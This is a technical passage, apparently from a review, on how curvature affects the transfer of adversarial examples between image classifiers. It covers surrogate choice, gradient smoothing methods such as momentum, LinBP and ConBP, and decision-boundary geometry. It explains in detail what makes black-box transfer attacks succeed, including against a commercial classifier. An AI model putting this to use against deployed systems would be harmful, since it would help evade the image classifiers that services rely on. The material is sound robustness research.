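The global smoothness constant L limits the linear prediction's error to at most ½Lε² for every input and every perturbation. L depends on the sharpest curvature anywhere in the input space, so this bound can be very loose near ordinary images. ReLU networks have no finite L because their gradients jump. For smooth networks, *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) derives an upper bound on a constant of this kind from the individual layers. If no layer increases the distance between two inputs, the bound is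 the sum of the layers' own constants.

Finite-difference curvature works for ReLU networks, but the result depends on the step size h. A small h may miss the crossings between linear regions that matter to an attack, and a large h averages over them.

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, define the local linearity error as

γ(ε, x) = max |loss at x + δ − loss at x − δ·g|

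where the maximum is over every δ within an l-infinity budget ε. This is the most useful of the four for judging the linear analysis, since it has the same units as the loss and covers transferred perturbations as well as direct ones. Whatever surrogate the attacker uses, the actual gain lies within γ of the predicted gain. Finding the maximum requires a search, for which Qin and colleagues used 50 steps of PGD, so a measured γ can be too low but not too high.

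Other versions do not search for the worst point within the budget. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) measures the error only at the FGSM perturbation. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) uses pairs of random perturbations and measures how far the loss between them departs from a straight line. A low value from either measure therefore does not rule out a large error for some other perturbation.

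### Ordinary and adversarially trained networks

In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) measured curvature before and after adversarial fine-tuning, which continues a network's training on adversarial examples. They used a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. They estimated the Hessian's eigenvalues from gradient differences at 100 random test images. Only a few of the 3,072 eigenvalues were large, and fine-tuning reduced them sharply.

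Their attack results support the same conclusion. If the loss is linear, FGSM is the best possible l-infinity attack, so any advantage of PGD over FGSM is a sign of curvature. With a budget of 4/255 on CIFAR-10, the ordinary network kept 38.0% accuracy under FGSM but only 0.2% under 20-step PGD, while the fine-tuned network kept 61.0% and 56.9%. The gap fell from about 38 percentage points to 4, so at this budget the gradient at the clean image is a poor guide to attacking the ordinary network but a fairly good one for the fine-tuned network.

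Low curvature can go with robustness even if, as Goodfellow and colleagues argued, adversarial examples arise because networks are too linear. A linear loss is dangerous only if its slope is steep, and adversarial training can make a loss both flatter and straighter. For a given slope, upward curvature helps the attacker. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also tested whether lower curvature was a cause of robustness or just a side effect. They fine-tuned a ResNet-18 to reduce its finite-difference curvature, without training on adversarial examples. Its accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255 rose from 0.0% to 36.3%, compared with 43.7% for full adversarial training.

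The data from Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues are also relevant to whether transferred attacks meet less curvature than direct ones. The average cosine between the gradient and the most curved direction was 0.43 for the ordinary CIFAR-10 network and 0.90 after adversarial fine-tuning, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions. In the fine-tuned network, a perturbation that points away from the gradient therefore tends to point away from the strongest curvature too. In the ordinary network, the most curved direction is typically about 65 degrees from the gradient, so a surrogate's perturbation could be closer to it than the gradient is. It is therefore more plausible for ordinary targets than for adversarially trained ones that the linear approximation fails sooner under transferred attacks, although the study did not measure curvature along perturbations from other models.

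Adversarial training does not always make the loss more linear. Qin and colleagues trained a wide residual network, WRN-28-10, on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 and varied the number of PGD steps used to make the training examples. γ was on the order of 10 with one or two steps and on the order of 0.1 with four or more. They attribute the large values to training that made the loss surface convoluted, which defeated the weak attack but left adversarial examples nearby.

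An error γ of 10 makes the linear prediction useless, since a cross-entropy of 10 means that the correct class has a probability below 0.01%. An error of 0.1 is tolerable for a direct attack with a predicted gain of 1.0, because the actual gain must then be between 0.9 and 1.1. Taking the l2 ratio as a rough guide, a transferred attack with an alignment of 0.3 has a predicted gain of 0.3, and its actual gain could be between 0.2 and 0.4. The same γ is therefore 10% of the predicted gain for the direct attack and 33% for the transferred attack.

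*Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* reports that, on 10,000 ImageNet images, linearity errors are about 100 times smaller for robust models than for a naturally trained one. The measure squares each deviation from linearity, so the typical deviation is about ten times smaller. It also uses random perturbations, and the loss may well be closer to linear along these than along adversarial ones.

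### Near-linearity at intermediate distances

The ordinary ResNet-18 was far from linear at 4/255, but theory gives reasons to expect networks with many input values to be nearly linear over the distances that attacks need. Bubeck and colleagues proved this for two-layer networks with random weights. They considered inputs of length √d, where d is the number of input values, and scaled the weights so that the output is typically around 1 in size. With high probability, the gradient's norm is then roughly constant, while the largest curvature in any direction is only about 1/√d, up to logarithmic factors.

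These two facts put the crossover budget at around √d, which is the length of the input, but a step of length around 1 along the gradient is enough to flip the sign of the output. For d = 3,072, √d is about 55, so the attack succeeds with a step much shorter than the one at which curvature matters. The gradient stays nearly constant only if the step is small compared with √d. At distances comparable to √d, the landscape may be very complicated.

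Bubeck and colleagues show that a fixed perturbation of length R switches a given ReLU unit with probability at most R√(2 ln d/d) + 1/d, which is about 7% for d = 3,072 and R = 1. Most units don't switch, so the gradient changes little even though the input crosses many linear regions.

The theorems cover smooth activations, and also ReLU when the network is sufficiently wider than its input. In both cases the width must grow more slowly than exponentially with d. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) extends the result to a broader class of units. Bubeck and colleagues also ran experiments on networks with one to six hidden layers. With one layer, and with d and the width both above 50, a single gradient step flipped the output in all 10,000 trials. Deeper networks needed larger dimensions to reach 100%.

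These networks are all untrained, which limits how far the theory applies to transfer. The curvature along any one direction chosen independently of the weights is usually even lower, around 1/d. A perturbation from an unrelated surrogate is such a direction, so the target's output should be very close to linear along it. However, two networks with independent random weights also have nearly orthogonal gradients, so the linear term is tiny too. Trained models have aligned gradients because they learned from similar data, and the theorems don't cover this alignment.

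*MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir, 2024) extends the theory to trained two-layer networks with smooth units. It assumes that all the training data lie in a flat subspace of the input space, and proves near-linearity for perturbations perpendicular to that subspace. Training on such data never changes the perpendicular part of the first layer's weights, so the network is still random in those directions. The proof covers only the gradient's component in those directions, and its constants are loose. With 3,000 perpendicular dimensions, 3,000 hidden units and a failure probability of 1%, the bound allows the gradient to change by about 1.3 over a step of length 1, which is more than the gradient's guaranteed length. The result describes what happens as the dimension grows, and does not establish linearity at the size of a CIFAR image.

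Melamed and colleagues therefore also measured linearity directly, on two models trained to resist attacks: a Swin-L transformer on ImageNet with an l-infinity budget of 4/255, and a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-100 (small images in 100 classes) with a budget of 8/255. They moved each test image towards the edge of the budget in 100 equal steps and recorded

α = ‖g(x + v) − g(x)‖ / ‖g(x)‖

where g is here the gradient of the network's output and v is the displacement so far. In random directions α stayed very small for both models. Along the gradient it was larger and varied much more between images, because small changes accumulated over the steps. Transferred perturbations, which usually have some alignment with the gradient but not much, probably fall somewhere in between. But the bound on the relative error is α divided by the alignment, so α must stay below 0.03 to guarantee an error under 10%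 at an alignment of 0.3.

The average α along the gradient was nearly the same for both models, although the ImageNet inputs have 49 times as many values. Melamed and colleagues take this as evidence of near-linearity, since the theory requires that α not grow with dimension. The evidence is weak because it comes from only two models, which also differ in architecture and training, and because the ImageNet budget allows only half as large a change per value.

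MALT, the attack that gives the paper its name, is a more practical test of the linear approximation. It uses a linear calculation at the clean image to choose which wrong classes to target, dividing the gap between each class's score and the top score by the norm of the difference between their gradients. It then runs an ordinary iterative attack on the nine most promising classes. On nine robust models, MALT matched or slightly beat AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks that picks its target classes by score alone. On Swin-L, accuracy was 59.84% under MALT and 59.90% under AutoAttack, and MALT ran about five times as fast. So gradients at the clean image are good enough to rank classes by how easily an attack can reach them. Ranking classes is much easier than predicting the size of a gain, because curvature that affects all classes about equally leaves the ranking unchanged.

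### A measurement across input dimensions

In *When cheap gradients fail*, Li, Thapa and colleagues (2026) measured the linear prediction's error at several input sizes. They tested quantum classifiers, which pass the input through a circuit of adjustable quantum operations and read the class scores from measurements. They simulated the circuits and used exact gradients. They took a single l2 step of size ε along the gradient g and divided the actual rise in the loss by the predicted rise, ε‖g‖, so a ratio of 1 means the linear prediction is exact.

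On MNIST digits, the ratio of the actual gain to the gain predicted by the linear analysis was 1.05 for images shrunk to 16 pixels, stayed near 1 up to 121 pixels, and fell to 0.83 at the full 784 pixels. At full size, the linear analysis overestimates the gain by about a fifth. This seems to conflict with the theory for random networks, in which larger inputs make a network more nearly linear.

The comparison changes more than the dimension, though. Li and colleagues set the budget to √d/32, so it grew from 0.125 to 0.875. The number of classes rose from 4 to 10, and the gradient's norm fell roughly as d^−0.73, or by a factor of about 17. If the curvature had stayed constant, the larger budget and smaller gradient would have made the curvature term about 120 times as large relative to the linear one. The deviation grew only from 5% to 17% in size, and it changed sign. If the deviation is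 mainly second-order, the loss must have become less curved in absolute terms as the dimension grew, and the linear prediction became worse because the step was longer and the gradient smaller.

Li and colleagues did not test transferred attacks, but they tilted the step away from the gradient in random directions, by up to 75 degrees. At 784 pixels, the deviation from the linear approximation was largest along the gradient and shrank towards zero as the step tilted away, so misaligned steps met less curvature. However, the linear term also shrinks with the tilt. At an alignment of 0.3, the relative error would be smaller than for the direct attack only if the deviation fell from 17% to below about 5% of ε‖g‖. A surrogate's perturbation is also not a random tilt. If models trained on similar data share their strongly curved directions as well as their gradients, transferred attacks could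 meet more curvature than this measurement suggests.

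## How a strongly curved surrogate misdirects the attack

Curvature in the target makes the linear prediction inaccurate. Curvature in the surrogate causes a separate problem, because the attacker uses the surrogate to choose a direction. On a linear surrogate, the gradient at the clean input would be the best possible direction (prediction 6). On a curved surrogate, the gradient changes as the input moves, and part of it comes from details of the surrogate that the target does not share.

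### Misleading slopes and private peaks

Two small examples show how a strongly curved surrogate can misdirect the attack. In both, the input has two values, x₁ and x₂. The target's loss rises at a rate of 1 along x₁ and does not depend on x₂, and the attacker has an l2 budget of 0.5.

Suppose first that the surrogate's loss is x₁ + 0.03 sin(100x₂). The second term is a ripple that never adds more than 0.03 to the loss, but its slope at the clean input is 3. The surrogate's gradient there is (1, 3), which has an alignment of only 0.32 with the target's. A single step along this gradient raises the target's loss by 0.16. An iterative attack with short enough steps raises it by almost 0.5, because it reaches the ripple's crest, where the ripple's slope is zero, after moving only 0.016 along x₂ and uses the rest of its budget on x₁.

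Now suppose the surrogate's loss is x₁ + 0.1x₂ + 5x₂². Its gradient at the clean input is (1, 0.1), which is almost perfectly aligned with the target's, so a single step raises the target's loss by 0.50 and the surrogate's by 0.51. But the surrogate's slope along x₂ grows as x₂ increases, so an iterative attack turns increasingly in that direction. With enough steps, it ends near (0.10, 0.49), where the surrogate's loss has risen by 1.35 but the target's by only 0.10.

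Recomputing the gradient helps in the first example and hurts in the second. Real surrogates probably have both kinds of curvature, spread over thousands of directions. They may also share some curvature with the target, in which case recomputing the gradient helps against both models. A difference in transfer between single-step and iterative attacks therefore indicates curvature, whichever attack transfers better.

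### Single-step and iterative attacks

Kurakin and colleagues found early evidence that single-step attacks transfer better than iterative ones, and the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues shows the same pattern for attacks from ResNet-50 on VGG-16. The benchmark result looks like the second example, since the iterative attack fooled ResNet-50 itself almost every time.

Iterative attacks sometimes transfer better than FGSM. In *Backpropagating Linearly Improves Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Guo, Li and Chen (2020) attacked CIFAR-10 models from a VGG-19 surrogate with an l-infinity budget of 0.03. FGSM fooled a wide residual network on 39.5% of images, and the iterative attack fooled it on 64.3%. The results for two other targets were similar. This comparison differs from the benchmark in its images, surrogate and budget, so it is hard to tell which difference reversed the benchmark's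 order.

In 2018 Wu and colleagues proposed an explanation based on local non-smoothness. *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates* (Miller and Vosoughi, 2020) says that Wu and colleagues' attack smooths the surrogate's gradient locally to avoid getting caught in peaks that only the surrogate has. In the ripple example, averaging the gradient over points spread along one full wavelength, about 0.06, would cancel the ripple's slope and leave only the part of the gradient that the target shares.

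Later attacks smooth the gradient in other ways. Momentum averages it over successive steps, and random resizing over altered copies of the image. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, momentum raised the iterative attack's success against VGG-16 from 36.5% to 57.9%, slightly above the 54.6% for FGSM. So iterative attacks did poorly in the early comparisons largely because they followed the surrogate's raw gradient too closely, which is not a reason to prefer the gradient at the clean input.

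### Undertrained surrogates

An attacker can also keep the same attack but use a less curved surrogate. Miller and Vosoughi did this by stopping the surrogate's training early. They trained five kinds of image network on CIFAR-10 for 90 epochs (passes through the training data) and computed attacks on the copy saved after every second epoch, with an l-infinity budget of 0.05. The targets were fully trained models from separate training runs. The table gives the targets' accuracy under attacks computed on a ResNet18 surrogate, so lower numbers mean better transfer.

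| Target | Plain iterative, fully trained surrogate | Plain iterative, best earlier epoch | With momentum, fully trained surrogate | With momentum, best earlier epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 22.4% | 2.2% | 15.6% | 2.2% |
| DenseNet121 | 21.6% | 2.1% | 15.9% | 2.2% |
| GoogLeNet | 35.4% | 5.6% | 26.6% | 5.6% |

Momentum lowers the target's accuracy by about 6 to 9 percentage points when the surrogate is fully trained, but makes no real difference when the surrogate is undertrained. If momentum works by carrying the attack past local peaks, the undertrained ResNet18 apparently has few of them.

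Picking the best epoch after seeing the results could exaggerate the benefit. However, for all but one of the attacks, the same epoch was best for every target, so an attacker could choose it by testing on other models of their own.

Alignment explains part of the effect. It rose sharply after epoch 30, when the training schedule cut the learning rate (the size of each weight update) by a factor of ten. In many of the pairs, alignment then stayed roughly level while transfer got worse, so something else must have changed later in training. Miller and Vosoughi measured the surrogates' curvature from gradient differences, following Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues. Curvature had a local minimum at the best epoch for four of the five architectures, and was significantly higher at the end of training for all five.

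The exception, MobileNetV2, had no such minimum and gained the least from undertraining. On ImageNet, a ResNet18 target kept about 21% accuracy whether or not the MobileNetV2 surrogate was undertrained. With DenseNet121 as the surrogate, undertraining cut the target's accuracy from 17.1% to 5.3%. The benefit also disappeared when adversarial training had made both models robust.

To separate the two factors, Miller and Vosoughi fitted a linear regression that predicts the target's accuracy under attack from the alignment, its square, the surrogate's curvature and a constant for each surrogate architecture. The regression had an R² of 0.68, and alignment and curvature were both significant predictors (p < 0.001). Those p-values are probably too small, because copies of one network from neighbouring epochs are far from independent. Training also changes much besides curvature.

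A second correlation gives more direct evidence about the mechanism. The more curved the surrogate, the more momentum improved on the plain iterative attack, with an average correlation of 0.86 across the surrogates. A growing number of local peaks would produce this correlation, but it is not obvious that a general decline in the surrogate's quality late in training would.

### The dispute over linear backpropagation

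Guo and colleagues took a VGG-19 surrogate trained on CIFAR-10 and made its last two blocks of layers linear by deleting every ReLU in them. This reduced its accuracy, so they trained it further.

They then found that they could leave the network intact and change only how the attacker computes the gradient. Backpropagation, the standard method, works backwards from the loss to the input and at each ReLU multiplies the signal by 1 if the unit was active and 0 if it was not. Their method, LinBP, runs the network forwards as usual, but on the way back it multiplies by 1 at every ReLU in the later layers, whether or not the unit was active. The attacker deliberately follows a direction that differs from the surrogate's true gradient.

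The table gives success rates against the wide residual network at a budget of 0.03.

| Source of the gradient | FGSM | Iterative attack |
|---|---|---|
| Original VGG-19 | 39.5% | 64.3% |
| ReLUs removed, no further training | 28.7% | 76.7% |
| ReLUs removed, best epoch of further training | 55.4% | 91.4% |
| LinBP on the original network | 55.6% | 91.6% |

Guo and colleagues present this as partial support for Goodfellow's hypothesis that transfer comes from the linear behaviour of networks. But they also found that removing too many ReLUs makes the surrogate so inaccurate that its gradients stop resembling those of the targets. As with the undertrained surrogates, transfer was best soon after a cut in the learning rate and then declined with further training.

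The same numbers fit prediction 6 badly. If the modified surrogate were close to linear, the iterative attack should have little advantage over FGSM, but its advantage grew from 25 to 36 percentage points. The earlier layers still contain ReLUs, so the whole network remains far from linear. The modification may have removed curvature peculiar to the surrogate and left curvature that the target shares and an iterative attack can exploit.

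A 2021 workshop paper disputed the credit given to linearity. Zhang, Benz and colleagues, in *Backpropagating Smoothly Improves Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, point out that LinBP changes two things at once. It makes the derivative of each unit constant, and it also removes the jump from 0 to 1 that the derivative of a ReLU makes at zero. Their alternative, ConBP, removes the jump but keeps the derivative nonlinear. On the backward pass it replaces the ReLU's derivative with that of softplus, a rounded version of ReLU, which rises gradually from 0 to 1:

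derivative at z = 1 / (1 + e^(−βz))

where z is the unit's input and β sets how abrupt the rise is. If linearity were what mattered, ConBP should do worse than LinBP.

On ImageNet with a VGG-19 surrogate, the comparison depended on how many layers the attacker changed. The table averages success rates over six other models.

| ReLU layers changed | LinBP | ConBP |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain iterative attack) | 37.7% | 37.7% |
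| 3 | 46.7% | 41.6% |
| 7 | 43.0% | 45.8% |
| 15 | 17.5% | 54.6% |

LinBP is better when the attacker changes only a few layers, but it does much worse when they change many, while ConBP keeps improving. With a ResNet-50 surrogate and a budget of 0.03, the plain iterative attack averaged 32.0%, LinBP 56.4% and ConBP 66.4%. These results use a rescaling step that LinBP needs on networks with skip connections (shortcuts that carry a signal past some layers). Without it, LinBP fell to 31.0%, while ConBP still reached 59.6%.

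The paper does not give the number of test images. Nearly all its success rates for individual models are whole percentages, as would be expected from a sample of only 100. If the sample was that small, differences of a few points could be due to chance, but the gap at 15 layers is too large for that.

ConBP shows that full linearity is unnecessary, but it is less clear whether continuity is the right explanation. With β = 1,000, the softplus derivative is still continuous, but it is almost identical to the ReLU's and should hardly change the attack. As β approaches zero, the derivative approaches a constant, which is the linear case. For VGG-19, Zhang, Benz and colleagues used β = 0.5, where the derivative rises only from 0.38 to 0.62 as the unit's input goes from −1 to 1. With this setting, ConBP is close to linear for units near their threshold but still treats strongly active units differently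 from strongly inactive ones.

With both methods, a small change in the input no longer switches a unit's contribution to the gradient fully on or off, which removes one source of the surrogate's curvature. ConBP probably does better in many layers because it keeps some information about which units are active, and the target's gradient depends on similar information.

### Smoothness and alignment at a fixed budget

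Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023) found in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* that some ways of making a surrogate smoother also turn its gradient away from the target's. Smoothness helps, as the methods so far suggest, but the smoothest surrogate available is therefore not always the best one for an attacker. They measured smoothness by the largest eigenvalue of the loss's Hessian, averaged over images, and alignment by the usual cosine between gradients. They formally defined a transfer as successful only when both models classify the clean image correctly and the perturbed one incorrectly.

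The following results are for CIFAR-10, with ResNet18 surrogates, a VGG16 target and PGD attacks at an l-infinity budget of 8/255. The success rates are averages over three training runs.

| Training of the surrogate | Alignment with VGG16 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.141 | 71.4% |
| Mild adversarial training | 0.139 | 82.7% |
| Penalty on the input gradient | 0.139 | 93.2% |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 0.196 | 94.1% |
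| Sharpness-aware minimisation with a penalty on the scores' derivatives | 0.219 | 96.6% |

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) trains a network to keep its loss low even when its weights change slightly. This also makes the loss somewhat smoother in the input and improves alignment.

The penalty on the input gradient gives the clearest evidence that the surrogate's curvature matters. Compared with standard training, it barely changed the average alignment but raised the success rate by 22 percentage points. The linear analysis cannot explain this increase, because its formula does not include the length of the surrogate's gradient and the target was no easier to attack. But the penalty made the surrogate much smoother, so its gradient stayed useful for more of the attack.

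Label smoothing trains the network to assign slightly less than full probability to the correct class and spread the remainder over the others. This also made the surrogates smoother, but alignment fell to 0.047, and the success rate was only about 45% to 47%. Smoothness helps little if the surrogate's gradient points in a direction that barely affects the target.

Across all the surrogates, with the same attack budget and target, the success rate had a correlation of 0.88 with alignment and 0.70 with smoothness. Alignment alone accounts for about 77% of the variation, and the two together account for 91%. Smoothness matters more at larger budgets. The surrogate's accuracy had almost no correlation with transfer, although all the surrogates were fairly accurate.

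The results for SAM show why neither measure is enough on its own. Surrogates trained with SAM were less smooth than those trained with the input-gradient penalty, but on CIFAR-10 they transferred better in 11 of 12 untargeted comparisons. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the surrogates trained with the penalty transferred better in 11 of 12. This qualifies the finding by Demontis and colleagues that stronger regularisation gives better surrogates.

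Smoothing the attack and smoothing the surrogate also seem to have partly overlapping effects. Zhang, Hu and colleagues used a vision transformer as the surrogate to attack a DenseNet121 on ImageNet, with a perturbation budget of 16/255. Plain PGD succeeded on 37.6% of images. Adding momentum and random resizing raised this to 75.3%. Keeping plain PGD but switching to a transformer trained with SAM raised it to 69.9%. Doing both gave 95.6%. The second transformer was also trained without the first one's pre-training and heavy data augmentation (training on altered or mixed images), so SAM may not account for all of the improvement from switching.

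### Why strong adversarial training lowers transfer again

Adversarial training makes the surrogate smoother, and the effect grows with the training budget. The training loss is the clean loss plus whatever the worst perturbation within the budget adds. Zhang, Hu and colleagues expand the added part around an image that sits at a local minimum of the loss. The linear term is then zero, which leaves

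added loss ≈ ½σε²

where σ is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian and ε the training budget. Training therefore pushes σ down, and a larger ε pushes harder. The assumption is doubtful, because real images rarely sit at a minimum, and with a nonzero gradient the added loss also contains a term ε‖g‖. But the measured curvature did fall as the training budget grew.

As the training budget grew, the surrogate's curvature fell steeply and then levelled off, because a surrogate that is already very smooth has little curvature left to lose. Its alignment with ordinary targets declined gradually throughout. Transfer therefore improves at small budgets, where the gain in smoothness outweighs the loss of alignment, and worsens again at large ones, where smoothness barely changes while alignment keeps falling.

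Attack success also rose and then fell against a commercial image classifier run by Alibaba Cloud. With ResNet50 surrogates trained on ImageNette and an attack budget of 8/255, the success rate was 18.6% for standard training, 35.0% for adversarial training at an l2 budget of 1, and 15.6% at an l2 budget of 5.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues suggest that alignment falls because adversarial training changes the data that the surrogate learns from. Larger perturbations produce images less like those that ordinary targets train on, so the surrogate and target learn increasingly different functions. They tested this idea by changing the training data in four other ways. Label smoothing and two methods that mix images greatly reduced alignment on both datasets, whereas masking parts of images reduced it only slightly on CIFAR-10 and hardly at all on ImageNette. These results support the hypothesis,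 but they do not show that adversarial training reduces alignment for the same reason.

If the explanation is right, the loss of alignment should depend on how the target was trained. Attacks from an ordinary ResNet18 succeeded on 22.5% of images against a VGG16 adversarially trained with a budget of 0.05, while attacks from a ResNet18 trained the same way as the VGG16 succeeded on 69.6%. Adversarial training can therefore align a surrogate well with robust models, even though it aligns it poorly with ordinary ones.

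### Robust models as surrogates in 2025

*Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, December 2025) tested adversarially trained surrogates on a wider range of architectures. The surrogates were four small networks, three convolutional and one a vision transformer, each in a standard and an adversarially trained version. The paper used these eight surrogates to attack both versions of eight larger networks, on 2,000 ImageNet images with an l-infinity budget of 16/255. The table gives the targets' average accuracy under attack.

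| Surrogate | Standard target | Adversarially trained target |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Adversarially trained | 26.6% | 13.2% |

Adversarially trained surrogates did better against both kinds of target, by 6 percentage points for standard targets and 35 for robust ones. Robust models also make many mistakes on clean images, which lowers every figure in the right-hand column. This affects both surrogates equally, so it cannot explain the difference between them.

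The results agree with the 2023 finding that moderate adversarial training helps, and the much larger effect on robust targets fits the pattern that models with similar training are better aligned. The results do not show whether strong adversarial training hurts, because every robust model was trained with the same budget of 2/255. Even this budget may not count as mild, because changing every value of a 224 by 224 colour image by 2/255 gives an l2 length of about 3, which is between the training budget of 1 that helped on ImageNette and the budget of 5 that hurt.

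The small advantage against standard targets may also reflect the choice of attack. This attack uses momentum and averages gradients along a path from a black image to the photograph, so it already smooths the gradient of an ordinary surrogate. In Jiang and Chen's experiments, a robust surrogate's advantage over an ordinary one shrank from 32 to 7 percentage points when the attack used randomly resized images. A plain iterative attack might have shown a larger advantage here.

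Awad and colleagues explain their results by shared features, since an attack on features that many models use should fool many models. They computed which pixels most influenced a DenseNet121's prediction for a photograph of an ostrich. In the adversarially trained version these pixels traced the head, body and legs, while in the standard version they were scattered over feathers and background. This explanation is compatible with the one based on smoothness and alignment, because models that rely on the same features should have similar gradients, but Awad and colleagues measured neither smoothness nor alignment.

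## Curved decision boundaries in the target

A transferred attack takes a step in a direction computed from the surrogate, and it succeeds if that step crosses the target's decision boundary. Success therefore depends on the shape of that boundary, which can be quite different from the shape of the loss.

### Loss curvature and boundary curvature

Let F be the target's score for a wrong class minus its score for the correct class. The target classifies an input correctly when F is negative, and the decision boundary is the set of inputs where F = 0. With two classes, the cross-entropy loss is ln(1 + e^F).

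Suppose the target is linear, so F = w·x + b and the boundary is flat. At the boundary, both classes have probability ½ and the curvature of the loss along w is ¼‖w‖², which is 100 when ‖w‖ = 20. Doubling w and b raises the curvature to 400 without moving the boundary.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017), in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, give a formula for the curvature of the boundary itself. At a boundary point z, in a direction v that runs along the boundary,

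κ = vᵀHv / (‖v‖² ‖∇F(z)‖)

where H is the Hessian of F at z. Dividing by the length of the gradient cancels any rescaling of the scores. Only directions along the boundary count, so the curvature of 100 in the example, which lies entirely across the boundary, drops out.

The size of κ is one over the radius of the circle that best fits the boundary in that direction. With F defined as above, a positive κ means that the boundary curves around the input, and a negative κ means that it bulges towards the input. Subtracting the scores in the other order flips the sign, so a reported sign is hard to interpret unless the convention is also given.

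As Sun (2025) notes in *Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack*, most studies of curvature and robustness measure the curvature of the loss or the scores, because it is easy to compute from derivatives.

### One gradient, three boundaries

Place the clean input at the origin of a plane and consider three targets:

- **Flat boundary:** F = x₁ − 1.
- **Misclassified ball:** F = 1 − (distance from x to the point (2, 0)). The target is wrong inside a ball of radius 1, so κ = −1.
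- **Correctly classified ball:** F = (distance from x to the point (−1, 0)) − 2. The target is right inside a ball of radius 2, so κ = ½.

At the clean input, all three targets have F = −1 and gradient (1, 0). A direct attack follows this gradient, and F increases exactly linearly along it until it reaches zero at distance 1. The linear analysis therefore makes the same prediction for all three.

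A surrogate's perturbation of length t at an angle θ to the gradient ends at (t cos θ, t sin θ). Setting F to zero there gives the crossing distance:

- **Flat boundary:** t cos θ = 1, so t = 1/cos θ.
- **Misclassified ball:** t² − 4t cos θ + 3 = 0, so t = 2 cos θ − √(4 cos²θ − 3).
- **Correctly classified ball:** t² + 2t cos θ − 3 = 0, so t = √(cos²θ + 3) − cos θ.

| Angle to the gradient | Alignment | Flat boundary | Misclassified ball | Correctly classified ball |
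|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 20° | 0.94 | 1.06 | 1.15 | 1.03 |
| 30° | 0.87 | 1.15 | 1.73 | 1.07 |
| 60° | 0.5 | 2 | never | 1.30 |
| 90° | 0 | never | never | 1.73 |
| 120° | −0.5 | never | never | 2.30 |

For the misclassified ball, the square root has no real value when cos²θ is below ¾, so a perturbation at an angle of more than 30 degrees misses the ball whatever its length. An attack with an alignment of 0.5 would succeed against the flat boundary at twice the direct distance, but it never reaches the ball.

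When the region the target classifies correctly is a ball, the 60-degree attack needs 1.30 times the direct distance, whereas the linear approximation predicts twice. The perpendicular attack succeeds at √3 (about 1.73) times the direct distance, which contradicts prediction 4 (that an attack does not transfer if the gradients are orthogonal). Even the 120-degree attack, which at first makes the target more confident, eventually succeeds. A second-order expansion at the clean input predicts that the perpendicular attack succeeds, but at 1.41 times the direct distance.

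Positive curvature can help an attacker only up to a limit. The best case is a boundary that forms a sphere centred on the input, because an attack in any direction then reaches it at the same distance. If the boundary curved round the input more tightly than that, its nearest point would be somewhere else. Negative curvature can hurt the attacker without any such limit. If the misclassified region is a ball of radius R whose nearest point is at distance d, an attack misses it whenever the sine of the angle between the attack and the direction to that point exceeds R/(R + d). A small enough ball therefore defeats every attack that is not almost perfectly aligned with that direction.

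A real target cannot resemble the correctly classified ball in every direction. If it did, random noise only 1.73 times as long as the smallest adversarial perturbation would nearly always fool it, because in thousands of dimensions almost all directions are nearly perpendicular to the gradient. But the review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) points out that most networks withstand random noise until its variance is very large.

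### Measurements on trained networks

Fawzi and colleagues measured boundary curvature in two small convolutional networks, LeNet and NiN, trained on CIFAR-10. For each of 1,000 images, they found the nearest boundary point and computed the curvature there in every direction. The boundary was almost flat in the large majority of directions and clearly curved in a few, and the curvatures were biased towards negative values.

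The curved directions were largely the same for different images. Directions that Fawzi and colleagues found from 100 training images also had unusually high curvature near images they had not used. Although the boundary is flat in most directions, adversarial perturbations lie disproportionately in the curved ones. The part of a perturbation that lay within 200 shared directions had 64% of the perturbation's full length for LeNet and 60% for NiN, compared with 25% for random noise.

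The decision boundary of a ReLU network has zero or undefined curvature at every point, the same problem that arises with the Hessian of the network's scores. Curvature measurements therefore describe averages over many sampled points, as *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018) notes.

Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, avoided the problem by using ResNet-50 networks with smooth units. They measured curvature at boundary points for 50 CIFAR-10 images and found both positive and negative curvature at every point. The average curvature was more negative for the ordinary network than for the adversarially trained one, whose boundary was flatter. Their stated sign convention matches the one used here, so the negative average means that an ordinary network's boundary bulges, on average, towards the input.

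Although the boundary bends one way on average, it bends the other way in some directions. Paiton and colleagues searched for the shortest perturbation that fools the network, then repeatedly for the shortest one perpendicular to all those already found. The table shows how many of 100 images had a boundary within a given length, inferred from the accuracies the paper reports.

| Network | Length | In the first direction | In the tenth direction |
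|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.1 | 46 | 12 |
| Ordinary | 0.25 | 98 | 89 |
| Adversarially trained | 1 | 60 | 19 |

Flat boundaries are very unlikely to produce these numbers. The shortest route to a flat boundary is perpendicular to it, so any direction at right angles to that route runs parallel to the boundary and never reaches it. CIFAR-10 has nine wrong classes for each image, so flat boundaries could account for at most nine directions. Yet the tenth direction still worked at a length of 0.25 for 89 images, and distances grew only slowly up to the fiftieth. If the search were inexact, later directions could still include a small component along the shortest route, but the distances would then probably grow much faster.

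Prediction 4 therefore fails on real networks in at least a few dozen directions. Those are a tiny share of the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, and Paiton and colleagues found them by searching on the target itself. An attacker whose surrogate has an orthogonal gradient benefits only if the surrogate's perturbation happens to point in one of these directions.

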